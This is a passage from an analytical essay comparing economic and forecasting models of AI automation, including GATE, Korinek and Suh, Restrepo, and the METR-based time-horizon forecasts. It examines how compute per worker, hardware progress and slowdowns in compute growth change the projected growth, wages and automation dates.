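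Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with three frictions together:

- Developers capture only part of the value of their research, which the model represents by dividing research spending by 10.
- Investors start with a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

Growth at 40% automation was then 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. It still became explosive around full automation.

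The first friction is weaker than it sounds because research spending has an exponent of only 0.14, so dividing that spending by 10 lowers the return on research by 28%. This helps explain why Potlogea and Ho report that the friction barely changes AI investment in the first year. The published equation for this friction would raise the return, presumably by mistake.

The second friction disappears before the 40% mark, because investors know that full automation is possible once AI automates more than 30% of tasks. Their earlier caution may still have left them with fewer chips. Growth would probably be slower in a test where investors stayed uncertain throughout.

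The third friction directly limits output. If displaced workers can't move, the greatest possible gain in the labour input as automation rises from 10% to 40% falls from 2.8-fold to 1.9-fold. Even a 1.9-fold gain leaves room for several years of 12% growth.

### What the published tests leave out

No published test of the model isolates compute per worker or the hardware trend. Potlogea and Ho varied rho and the three frictions. The post that introduced *GATE* in March 2025 reports that under "conservative assumptions", such as modest returns to hardware and software research, the world could still build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The post doesn't separate the effects of hardware and software.

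In its answers to common questions, Epoch AI lists the training requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research as the inputs that seem to matter most. The list is based on the team's experience with the model, and in the documentation they promise a proper sensitivity analysis later. Compute per worker isn't on the list. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, couldn't tell whether including running compute made any difference, according to Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*.

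The equations suggest that compute per worker should matter little during the first surge in growth. When AI first reaches tasks at position 0.3, the most expensive AI workers need $50,000 of chips each, and most of the others cost a few dollars or less. If each needed ten times as much compute, most would still be far cheaper than people. Near full automation, an AI worker costs millions or billions of dollars at first, so a tenfold error in compute per worker could matter much more. The model's estimates are also least reliable at that stage.

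The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin varied inputs one at a time on the model's website in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| FLOP gap cut from 55% to 40% of the remaining distance | Surge in growth starts in 2028 instead of 2027 |
| Training requirement raised to the maximum, 10⁴¹ FLOP | Growth still reaches 10% around 2030 |

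Fradkin found the first result suspicious because nobody has a good estimate of the FLOP gap. Benzell objected to the second because a useful model should allow that growth may never take off.

The surge comes so early because of the automation curve. With the default settings, AI starts to take over new tasks at 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI considered about a decade of growth away from the largest training run of 2024. But in the model, extra compute for running AI can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. Automation can therefore start after a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, which the computing power in the model's first year could nearly supply alone.

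Narrowing the gap to 40% raises that starting point by 1.6 orders of magnitude, and the planner covers the difference in a year. Raising the full training requirement to its maximum adds 4.5 orders of magnitude to the endpoint but only two to the starting point, because the gap is a fixed share of the distance. Growth begins early in both tests because neither moves the starting point very far. To delay growth, a sceptic would have to raise the training requirement and narrow the gap together, or limit how far running compute can replace training.

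### Default predictions against events

In the default run, world output grows 23% in 2027, and the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By the end of 2025, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips, roughly 1% of that amount. Including servers, buildings and research would still leave the total far below $25 trillion.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho put the pay of all the world's workers at around $50 trillion a year, much of which could go to AI after full automation. On that measure, $25 trillion is worth spending if it brings full automation forward by more than about six months. Unlike real investors, the planner also knows in advance that full automation is possible and how much computing it will take.

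Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Benzell estimated that about a quarter of employment is work people can do remotely. He argued that AI would have to automate all of it for growth to get near such a figure, because there would be no time to build machines for physical work.

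The investment chosen by the model's planner never happened, which is strong evidence against the planner as a description of how people behave. It is much weaker evidence against the rest of the model, because the growth forecast for 2027 depends on that investment. The formulas for compute per worker and hardware progress could be right even if growth in 2027 is ordinary. Testing them would require running the model with actual investment, and the published results don't include such a run.

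Adding the first two frictions lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons for the remaining gap, such as fear of future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and a tendency to assume that life will go on as normal. They can't say which matters most. They also take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that AI's possible harms count against that conclusion.

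That inference seems weak. An investment prediction wrong by a factor of tens could mean that investors are making a huge mistake, or that the model omits something investors can see, which Potlogea and Ho accept is possible. Epoch AI's documentation more cautiously describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, useful mainly for seeing how automation might unfold. It also warns that the model's early spending can differ a lot from real spending because the model calculates the best plan rather than copying current behaviour.

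### Too fast for economists, too slow for AI forecasters

Benzell mainly recommended dropping the planner and letting users set the saving rate. In the model, labour income shifts almost entirely to the owners of chips and other capital. Those owners may save more or less than workers do, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. A single planner choosing for the whole world can't represent either effect. Letting users set the rate would also make it easier to test the effect of hardware trends, because users could hold investment fixed while changing the trend.

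He also criticised using a single rho for every pair of tasks, which assumes that trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as hard to substitute for each other as any other two tasks. Because the scarcest essential tasks limit output, he advised users to choose a more negative rho than the average pair of tasks would suggest. Golub objected to keeping rho fixed over time, because an AI that now helps an experienced worker with routine tasks might later replace or manage that worker, which would change how the two combine.

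Both economists nevertheless liked how the model connects computing to labour. Benzell called its division of running compute by compute per worker the best version of the idea he had seen. Golub praised its separate treatment of better algorithms and better chips, but was less comfortable with the idea of accumulating labour. In his view, an economy accumulates chips and ideas, and can use them to start or stop AI workers as needed.

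The model also ignores duplicated training. It combines all training into one ever-growing run, while several companies actually train similar systems separately. Benzell suggested dividing training compute by five, for five leading developers, and guessed that this might delay automation by only a year. A factor of five is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a delay of a year or less seems right at the pace the planner increases training compute.

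Greenblatt thought the model was too conservative. Even its most aggressive preset scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He objected to its "fatal assumptions", which amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than humans. Such AI might do research more effectively, build chip factories faster or find a way around the existing supply chain. He also noted that the model includes no computing for research experiments, although he believed developers used more for these than for training or useful work.

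Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both directions is a reason for moderate confidence in the model. It leaves out robots, market power and the time organisations take to adopt technology, all of which would slow growth. It also leaves out AI's effect on general technology, which would speed growth up. They concede that it can't represent an explosion in software alone, because algorithms in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew more than 1,000%. They argue that adding bottlenecks until the results looked reasonable would mean choosing the answer in advance.

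This is a fair defence of leaving the frictions optional, but errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. Leaving out robots directly affects compute per worker, because the formula counts only computation, even for physical work. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, adding a $100,000 robot to each worker would make a tenfold error in compute per worker matter much less, at least for the cheap workers in the first half of the table.

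A technical limit on training could have the opposite effect. *GATE* cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. These figures count physical operations, so better algorithms could still raise effective compute by the model's maximum of 10,000-fold, to between 10³² and 10³⁵. The hardest tasks need at least 10³⁴. If training stalled near that level, AI would permanently need much more running compute to make up for the missing training, and the effect of a tenfold error in compute per worker would no longer disappear within months.

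## Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo: compute needs that differ by task

*GATE* gives every task its own compute per worker, but it is hard to trace its results back to a single input. Two economic models also let compute needs differ by task and are simple enough to solve largely by hand. They therefore make it easier to see where a tenfold error in those needs matters. They also track wages, and here they seem to disagree. In one, wages collapse as AI approaches full automation. In the other, workers as a group end up at least as well paid as they were before AI. (Figures in this section are new calculations unless the text names a source.)

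### A frontier that moves through the tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into tiny tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines at any moment can do all tasks below a certain computation limit and none above it. This limit rises exponentially at a rate g, which Korinek and Suh assume rather than explain.

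In Korinek and Suh's main model, a task's complexity ranking determines only when machines can take it over. From then on, one unit of capital does as much of the task as one worker, however complex it is, so AI workers are no more expensive on harder tasks. Korinek and Suh define complexity as the computation needed to carry out a task, but in their equations it works like a training requirement.

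Tasks combine through the rho formula from the minimal model. The simulations use a rho of −1, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in *GATE* or under Davidson's best guess.

Wages depend on whether labour is scarce. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, labour stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is capital and L is labour. When this holds, each automated task has more capital than each human task has workers, so an extra worker is worth more than an extra machine. When it fails, some people go back to working alongside machines on automated tasks, and a worker earns only what a machine earns.

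The simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. With that much capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. The wage would by then have fallen 64%, from 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units. More capital raises the 82% threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four distributions of task complexity.

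| Scenario | Distribution of complexity | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit; the share of tasks left to people shrinks 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost as fast |
| Baseline AGI | An upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Speeds up to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | An upper limit, which machines reach in 5 years | Speeds up sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
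| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but the rest have no upper limit | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are inputs from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Korinek and Suh never give g a numerical value, so the same scenario can describe very different distances to full automation. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, offers two possible growth rates. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, while chip efficiency alone doubled every two years.

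| Growth of the frontier | Distance left in the 20-year scenario | Distance left in the 5-year scenario | Delay if every task needs ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 20 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 1 year |
| Doubling every two years | 3 OOMs | 0.75 OOMs | 6.6 years |

At the slower speed, a tenfold error would more than double the wait in the aggressive scenario.

The growth rate after full automation doesn't depend on compute at all. Output is then A × (K + L), where A is productivity, and long-run growth equals

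(A − ρ − δ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (4%), δ is the share of capital that wears out each year (10%), and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (2). With A at 0.5, growth is 18% a year, which requires households to save 56% of output. If they saved 30%, the economy would grow 5% a year, and if they saved 20%, it wouldn't grow at all, because new machines would only replace worn-out ones. The 18% therefore depends mainly on how much households save and how productive capital is.

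### A thick tail of hard tasks

If task complexity has no upper limit, people always have some tasks to themselves, and the outcome depends on how quickly their share of tasks shrinks. In the business-as-usual scenario, that share shrinks at a rate λ × g, where a small λ means a thick tail, with many very hard tasks. Korinek and Suh derive three outcomes, shown here with the parameters from their simulations.

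| Rate at which human tasks disappear (λ × g) | Long-run output growth | Long-run wages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% a year | Twice that rate | Grow as fast as output |
| 9% to 18% a year | 18% a year | Grow more slowly than output |
| Above 18% a year | 18% a year | Fall to what a machine earns |

Moderate automation raises wages because it puts plentiful capital to use on more tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Beyond 9% a year, capital can't accumulate fast enough to keep up. (The published proposition has labour's share of income rising to 100% in the middle case, but its proof has the share falling to zero.)

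With a thick tail, an error in the trend changes long-run growth, but an error in the level does not. If every task needs ten times as much compute, the tail keeps its shape, so output still grows 2% a year. The economy runs one year or 6.6 years behind, depending on the speed of the frontier, which lowers output by 2% or 12%. Halving g halves long-run growth to 1%.

A tail that thick is a strong assumption. If compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase would automate only 1% of the remaining tasks, whereas in Davidson's model four such increases take AI from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. AI's low revenue fits a thick tail, but its progress in mathematics and programming suggests a thinner one, at least in those fields.

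Even with a thick tail, wages eventually fall if the economy also needs something that investment can't expand. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, and output eventually stops growing.

A government could also create a tail by reserving some tasks for people. In the 20-year scenario, the policy that maximises long-run wage growth starts to hold back automation after year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing, but output is eventually only a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

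### A price in compute for every kind of work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts compute per worker at the centre of the model. For each kind of work w,

X(w) = L(w) + Q(w) / α(w)

X is the amount of work done, L the number of people doing it and Q the compute assigned to it. The requirement α(w) is the compute that replaces one person. *GATE* has a similar formula, but its requirement falls as training runs grow.

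Restrepo's two main assumptions are that developers eventually find a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the world's total compute grows without limit. He also assumes constant returns to scale across all kinds of work. For physical work, he treats Q as a bundle of computation and energy.

The argument depends on a distinction between essential work, which Restrepo calls "bottleneck" work, and supplementary work. Work is essential if indefinite growth in output requires indefinite growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Hospitality and crafts may be supplementary, since the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of them.

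Suppose people alone do some essential job while compute keeps growing. The number of people is fixed, so their work becomes increasingly valuable compared with the compute that could replace them. Eventually, moving some compute to the job raises output. The same is true of every essential job, so AI ends up doing at least part of each.

From then on, a person in a job with requirement α simply saves α units of compute. People do best in the job where they save the most. If all work is essential, output becomes

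Y = A × (Q + H)

where H is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce in those jobs, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. Three results follow:

- Output grows at the same rate as Q in the long run, because H is fixed.
- A worker earns A × α, using the α of the most compute-intensive job that person can do.
- Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero.

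People keep earning because compute always has other uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people finding it worthwhile to trade with ants. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its wages can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, because firms would then automate it.

### Every requirement ten times higher

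An example shows which of these results depend on α. Suppose there are a billion workers and two jobs, and output is the square root of X₁ × X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done in each job. Both jobs are therefore essential. Replacing a worker takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the easy job and 10¹⁶ in the hard one, and any worker can do either. Compute starts at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, roughly the total capacity of the world's AI chips in January 2026, and grows 2.6-fold a year. The example also assumes that the necessary software already exists and that every chip runs AI.

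AI starts with the easy job, and people gradually move to the hard one. AI enters the hard job once total compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP/s, enough to replace all one billion people there.

| Result | Original requirements | Both requirements ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Last people leave the easy job | After 2.0 years | After 4.4 years |
| AI enters the hard job | After 6.8 years | After 9.2 years |
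| Wage after 5 years, relative to before AI | 4.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Highest wage, relative to before AI | 10 times | 10 times |
| Output after 10 years, relative to before AI | 220 times | 31 times |
| Labour's share of income after 10 years | 5% | 32% |
| Long-run growth of output | 2.6-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year |

These are not forecasts, since the example leaves out factories, land and other limits. But the pattern holds generally in Restrepo's model, because raising every α tenfold is equivalent to dividing the world's compute by ten. When compute is the constraint, this delays everything by 3.3 doublings of compute, or 2.4 years in this example.

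The wage ceiling stays the same because each unit of compute produces a tenth as much, but each worker saves ten times as many units. The ceiling depends on the ratio between the two compute requirements. If only the hard job needed ten times as much compute, the highest wage would rise from 10 to 32 times the old wage, because people would have a larger advantage in the work they ended up doing.

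Suppose instead that software is the constraint, and nobody works out how to automate the hard job until ten years after the start. By then there is enough compute in both cases, so AI enters the job on the same day. Until then, only people can do the hard job, and their wages climb well above the ceiling, to 46 times the old level in the original case and 15 times with the higher requirements. When the software arrives, wages in both cases fall to 10 times the old level.

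Restrepo calls these two paths compute-binding and algorithm-binding. Total wages rise smoothly when compute binds, though some workers are worse off for a while. When algorithms bind, wages can jump or crash suddenly. Davidson expects that there will usually be enough chips to run any AI that developers can train, which suggests the algorithm-binding path. In that case, a tenfold error in α would change wages and output along the way but not the date of automation.

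Over a longer period, growth in compute matters more than α. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. With *GATE*'s 3.6 billion workers, machines would match the human workforce's compute between 2034 and 2039 if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Labour's share could then be at most half, if the software existed. If capacity only doubled every two years, machines would reach that point between 2048 and 2061. The hundredfold range in the brain estimates shifts the date by 5 to 13 years, while the difference in growth rates shifts it by 14 to 23.

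### When AI also does science

Restrepo extends the model by letting compute do research, which raises a technology level Z that multiplies output. Ideas get harder to find as Z rises, at a rate set by β. Long-run growth becomes

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The Bloom estimate used earlier corresponds to a β of about 3.1, if doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. At that value, science adds about a third to the growth rate. Restrepo also derives the share of compute a patient society should devote to research in the long run. That share is about 12% with Korinek and Suh's values for ρ and η and compute growing 2.6-fold a year. It is larger early on if science starts out behind.

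The size of α still doesn't appear in the growth formula, but it now affects wages. Technology multiplies what a worker produces, so the wage ceiling rises at the same rate as Z instead of staying fixed. If every α is ten times higher, in science as well as production, AI does less research, and Z is about half as high at any given date. The wage ceiling is then about half as high too, which is again a delay of 3.3 doublings.

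When Korinek and Suh extend their model to include automated research, output heads towards infinity within a finite time once enough tasks are automated, and wages rise with it. With the same estimate of research returns, automating half of research would be enough for this if machines could also do 84% of production. This condition assumes weaker bottlenecks than their main model does, which makes an explosion easier. The main difference from Restrepo is that their economy can reinvest its extra output in more capital, whereas Restrepo's compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes.

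### Why wages collapse in one model but not the other

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, whereas Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is a fall from the wage at today's partial automation. In their model, the wage would be 0.5 with no automation, is 1.4 today, and returns to 0.5 under full automation. This is consistent with Restrepo's result, but a worker today would still lose 64% of their wage.

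Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this point about the starting date in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, and consider gains for workers much less certain than he does. Restrepo's proof also requires compute and labour to be the only scarce inputs. Epoch AI argues in an essay that wages could fall if AI workers multiply faster than other physical capital, since computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy too. That is plausible in the long run, but wages could still fall while the physical capital is being built.

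### Where the compute comes from

For growth projections, Thompson and colleagues' most important objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. They point out that yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Improvement in AI chips hasn't slowed in the same way so far. By the group's figures, hardware efficiency for language models rose 45-fold from 2014 to 2023, doubling every 1.6 years. But the group expects AI chips to reach the same physical limits eventually.

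If chips stopped improving, compute could grow only as fast as spending on it. Suppose the world invests a fixed share s of output in chips, and a dollar buys h units of compute. Ignoring wear, compute in Restrepo's model then grows at the rate

s × A × h

If α is ten times higher, A falls to a tenth of its value, and so does long-run growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which also includes ordinary capital, long-run growth falls only to a fifth. Restrepo's finding that α doesn't affect long-run growth therefore holds only if compute grows at the same rate regardless of how much AI earns.

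An upper limit on compute would make the effect of α permanent. In the two-job example, if the world's capacity levelled off at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, AI would enter the hard job with the original requirements but never with the higher ones. Thompson and colleagues think something like this could happen if AI's cost per task falls too slowly to justify further investment. They cite computer vision research that found people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks AI can already do, even if costs halved every year. The 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score makes this somewhat less likely for language models.

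Someone must also finance the chips, and Edhan and Hellman show that rapid automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages from which workers save. Automation becomes self-sustaining once the owners of capital and AI workers save enough to pay for the next round of investment. Shifting income to those owners helps even if output temporarily falls. This complicates Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate, which comes from a model in which a single typical household saves more than half of all output.

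Korinek and Suh's frontier also advances at a fixed rate, whatever happens to wages. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, make its advance depend on the data that firms collect as they produce. When tasks depend strongly on one another and the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, so a long tail of human work always remains, but wages still stagnate. People keep those tasks only because their labor costs less than machines, so any rise in wages encourages more automation. Korinek and Suh's thick tail supports wages because they make the much stronger assumption that machines can't do the remaining tasks at any price. When Farboodi and colleagues let firms accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive but wages still stagnate in the long run.

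### Moving between jobs, and having enough

Both models let workers move instantly to whatever work they can still do. Korinek and Suh relax this by limiting how complex a task each worker can handle. The shrinking group who can do the most complex tasks then earns more and more, while everyone else earns the same as a machine. They also consider compute that suits only certain tasks. If many tasks become automatable at once, this compute earns very high returns at first, and wages fall as firms install it. Wages recover once AI has taken over those tasks completely. Restrepo's model can tie skills to particular jobs. Workers in a field then always take a pay cut when they lose its last human task, if algorithms are what limits automation. These changes affect who loses and for how long, but not Restrepo's long-run growth rate, which still equals the growth rate of compute.

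Limits on what people want, which Erdil and Besiroglu also considered, would affect long-run growth. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's production function combines technology with tastes, so assuming constant returns means assuming that people never tire of having more. If people do tire of more, or if they value some goods only because others can't have them, doubling the world's compute might add little that anyone wants, whatever the value of α.

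Restrepo does address the related worry that some work needs a human touch. He gives such work a very high α, since enough compute might make up for what a machine therapist lacks. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, but concede that this hardly matters for growth. The economy can keep expanding as long as AI can do enough of the other work.

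## Two forecasts from late 2025: automation dates when compute growth slows

Restrepo's model assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. In late 2025 two groups of forecasters estimated how far a slowdown would set AI back. One found delays of two to seven years. When the other lowered its projections for compute and research staff, its date moved by only about a year. Part of the difference comes from how each group treats experiments, the trial runs in which researchers test new algorithms. If AI labour can make up for scarce experimental compute, slower hardware matters much less. (Figures in this section that name no source are new calculations from the published formulas.)

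### Why a slowdown counts twice

METR measures AI's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time it takes a person, that AI completes at a given success rate. An AI with a one-week horizon at an 80% success rate completes four out of five tasks that take a person a week. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

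Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this trend to compute with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is Erdil and Besiroglu's research equation with experimental compute in place of research spending. It has no term for human or AI researchers, so it rules out a software explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

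If E grows steadily, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast, which gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute for both training and experiments halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute for each grows ten percentage points a year more slowly, growth in the time horizon falls by 4.5 points because training runs are smaller, and by another 4.3 because fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress.

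To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened a little at the top. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

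With ε at 0.454, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a tenfold error in a task's estimated training requirement shifts its automation date by about 11 months. Compute per worker has no effect on the date, because the model excludes the chips used to run trained AI systems.

### Delays under OpenAI's own projection

For their slowdown scenario, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and held spending growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They assumed FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that.

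| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. The last row assumes that the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. The data is limited, but this assumption more than triples the delay for the same milestone.

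The first two rows also imply that the time horizon would double about every year and a half after the slowdown, which corresponds to compute growing roughly 1.6-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Better chips would then supply most of the growth in compute, so hardware progress would matter more. Halving the 49% yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar would slow the time horizon's growth by around 40%, compared with 16% at the old pace of compute growth. These figures are rough because the published delays are in whole years.

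In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, giving them two thirds of the weight and experimental compute one third. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because training still needs compute and the staff grows slowly. Whitfill and colleagues say hiring would probably slow along with compute growth, since the same investment pays for both.

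### Coding first, then judgement

AI could supply far more research labour. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the same METR trend but includes the effect of AI speeding up the research. It replaced the model behind AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025.

The model follows a single leading AI developer through three milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the developer's whole coding staff, using 5% of its compute.
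- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, using 1% of the compute. The model calls this judgement "research taste".
- Superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Takeoff, in this model, is the time from the first milestone to the last.

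The developer divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks AI can do. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by choosing a time horizon that would be long enough and extrapolating METR's trend to that horizon.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a page where the model's developers answer questions, summarizes the remaining steps. Human and AI coders combine across tasks with a rho of −2, which creates strong bottlenecks. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so having a hundred times as many coders speeds up coding only about tenfold. Coding and experimental compute together determine how many experiments get done, and research judgement determines how much each experiment is worth. A researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times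 as much from an experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces researchers as it overtakes them, starting with the weakest.

With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model's median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030. Lifland's own forecast is mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. That forecast includes a 10% chance of a date by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. The model's median takeoff lasts five years, but Lifland expects about two.

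### Which inputs move the dates

The date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on three inputs, all of which concern the time horizon. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's judgement improves. The table gives the published results for these four inputs and for one of six others that can lengthen takeoff considerably.

| Input | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | Largest reported change | Automated Coder in 2049 instead of 2028 |
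| The same | Doublings stop getting easier | Automated Coder 5 years later, in 2034 |
| Present doubling time | About 4 months, with no easing | Automated Coder in 2030 instead of 2034 |
| The same | 9.5 months | Automated Coder in late 2039 |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Raised to the maximum, with less easing | Automated Coder in 2038 |
| How fast AI's judgement improves with effective compute | Not given | Largest effect on takeoff, with no figure in years |
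| How far AI must surpass the best researcher to beat experts in every field | Unfavourable value | Takeoff longer than 6.5 years |

The first input has such a large effect because it compounds with each doubling. Suppose the next doubling takes four months at a steady pace of progress and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The time horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months. At 95% this takes 80 months, and at 100% it never happens. The forecasters expect doublings to get somewhat easier because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. But nobody can measure the rate well, and Thomas Kwa, who found the 21-year swing, writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that he wouldn't endorse a forecast that depends on it so heavily.

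Compute growth isn't among the most influential inputs, partly because the forecasters enter it as a fixed path. Their comparison of the new model with the AI 2027 model is the best published guide to its effect. The AI 2027 model predicted that a superhuman coder, a stricter standard than the Automated Coder, would arrive in January 2027, while the new model predicts December 2031.

| Revision | Delay |
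|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting experimental compute as an input to research | About 1 year |

So compute accounts for between one and two of the five years. It matters more in takeoff. In the developers' tests, delaying the Automated Coder to about 2040 lengthened takeoff to just over four years, whichever input caused the delay, compared with 2.7 years in a case with an earlier start. The developers think this is mainly because compute would be growing more slowly by then.

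The compute needed to run each AI researcher ranks lower still and, as in Davidson's ranking, doesn't appear on the list. The formulas suggest why. Suppose AI does all the coding, and coding and experiments have equal weight in research. If each AI coder needed ten times as much compute, the same chips would run a tenth as many. Coding would slow to about a third of its former pace, because adding parallel coders brings diminishing returns, and research as a whole would slow to 55% of its former pace. A tenfold cut in experimental compute would slow research slightly more, to 45%.

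Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the original, and leaves out compute per worker. It assumes that human work on the tasks AI can't do is always the bottleneck. It also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, in line with the measured growth of installed compute, and then progressively more slowly. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032. That date depends most on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute must grow to automate more of the work. In Kwa's range, raising the automated share of research tasks from half to 73% takes anywhere from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

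### Can research labour replace experiments?

Research labour plays no role in the main equations of Whitfill and colleagues. In the AI Futures model, labour and experimental compute can replace each other fairly well, with a substitution parameter of −0.155. At zero, the formula would be a simple product like Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, in which more of one input can always make up for less of the other. The forecasters chose a slightly negative value because they found it implausible that unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress with a fixed staff.

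The table shows how much research would speed up if everyone doing it worked faster, and how much it would slow down with half the experimental compute. The calculations use equal weights in the AI Futures formula and hold research judgement constant. The other columns omit diminishing returns to overall research effort.

| Change | Compute only (Whitfill and colleagues) | With researchers (their appendix) | AI Futures formula | Simple product, equal weights |
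|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour 10 times as fast | 1× | 4.7× | 2.9× | 3.2× |
| Labour 100 times as fast | 1× | 22× | 6.7× | 10× |
| Labour 1,000 times as fast | 1× | 100× | 13× | 32× |
| Half the experimental compute | 0.5× | 0.8× | 0.8× | 0.7× |

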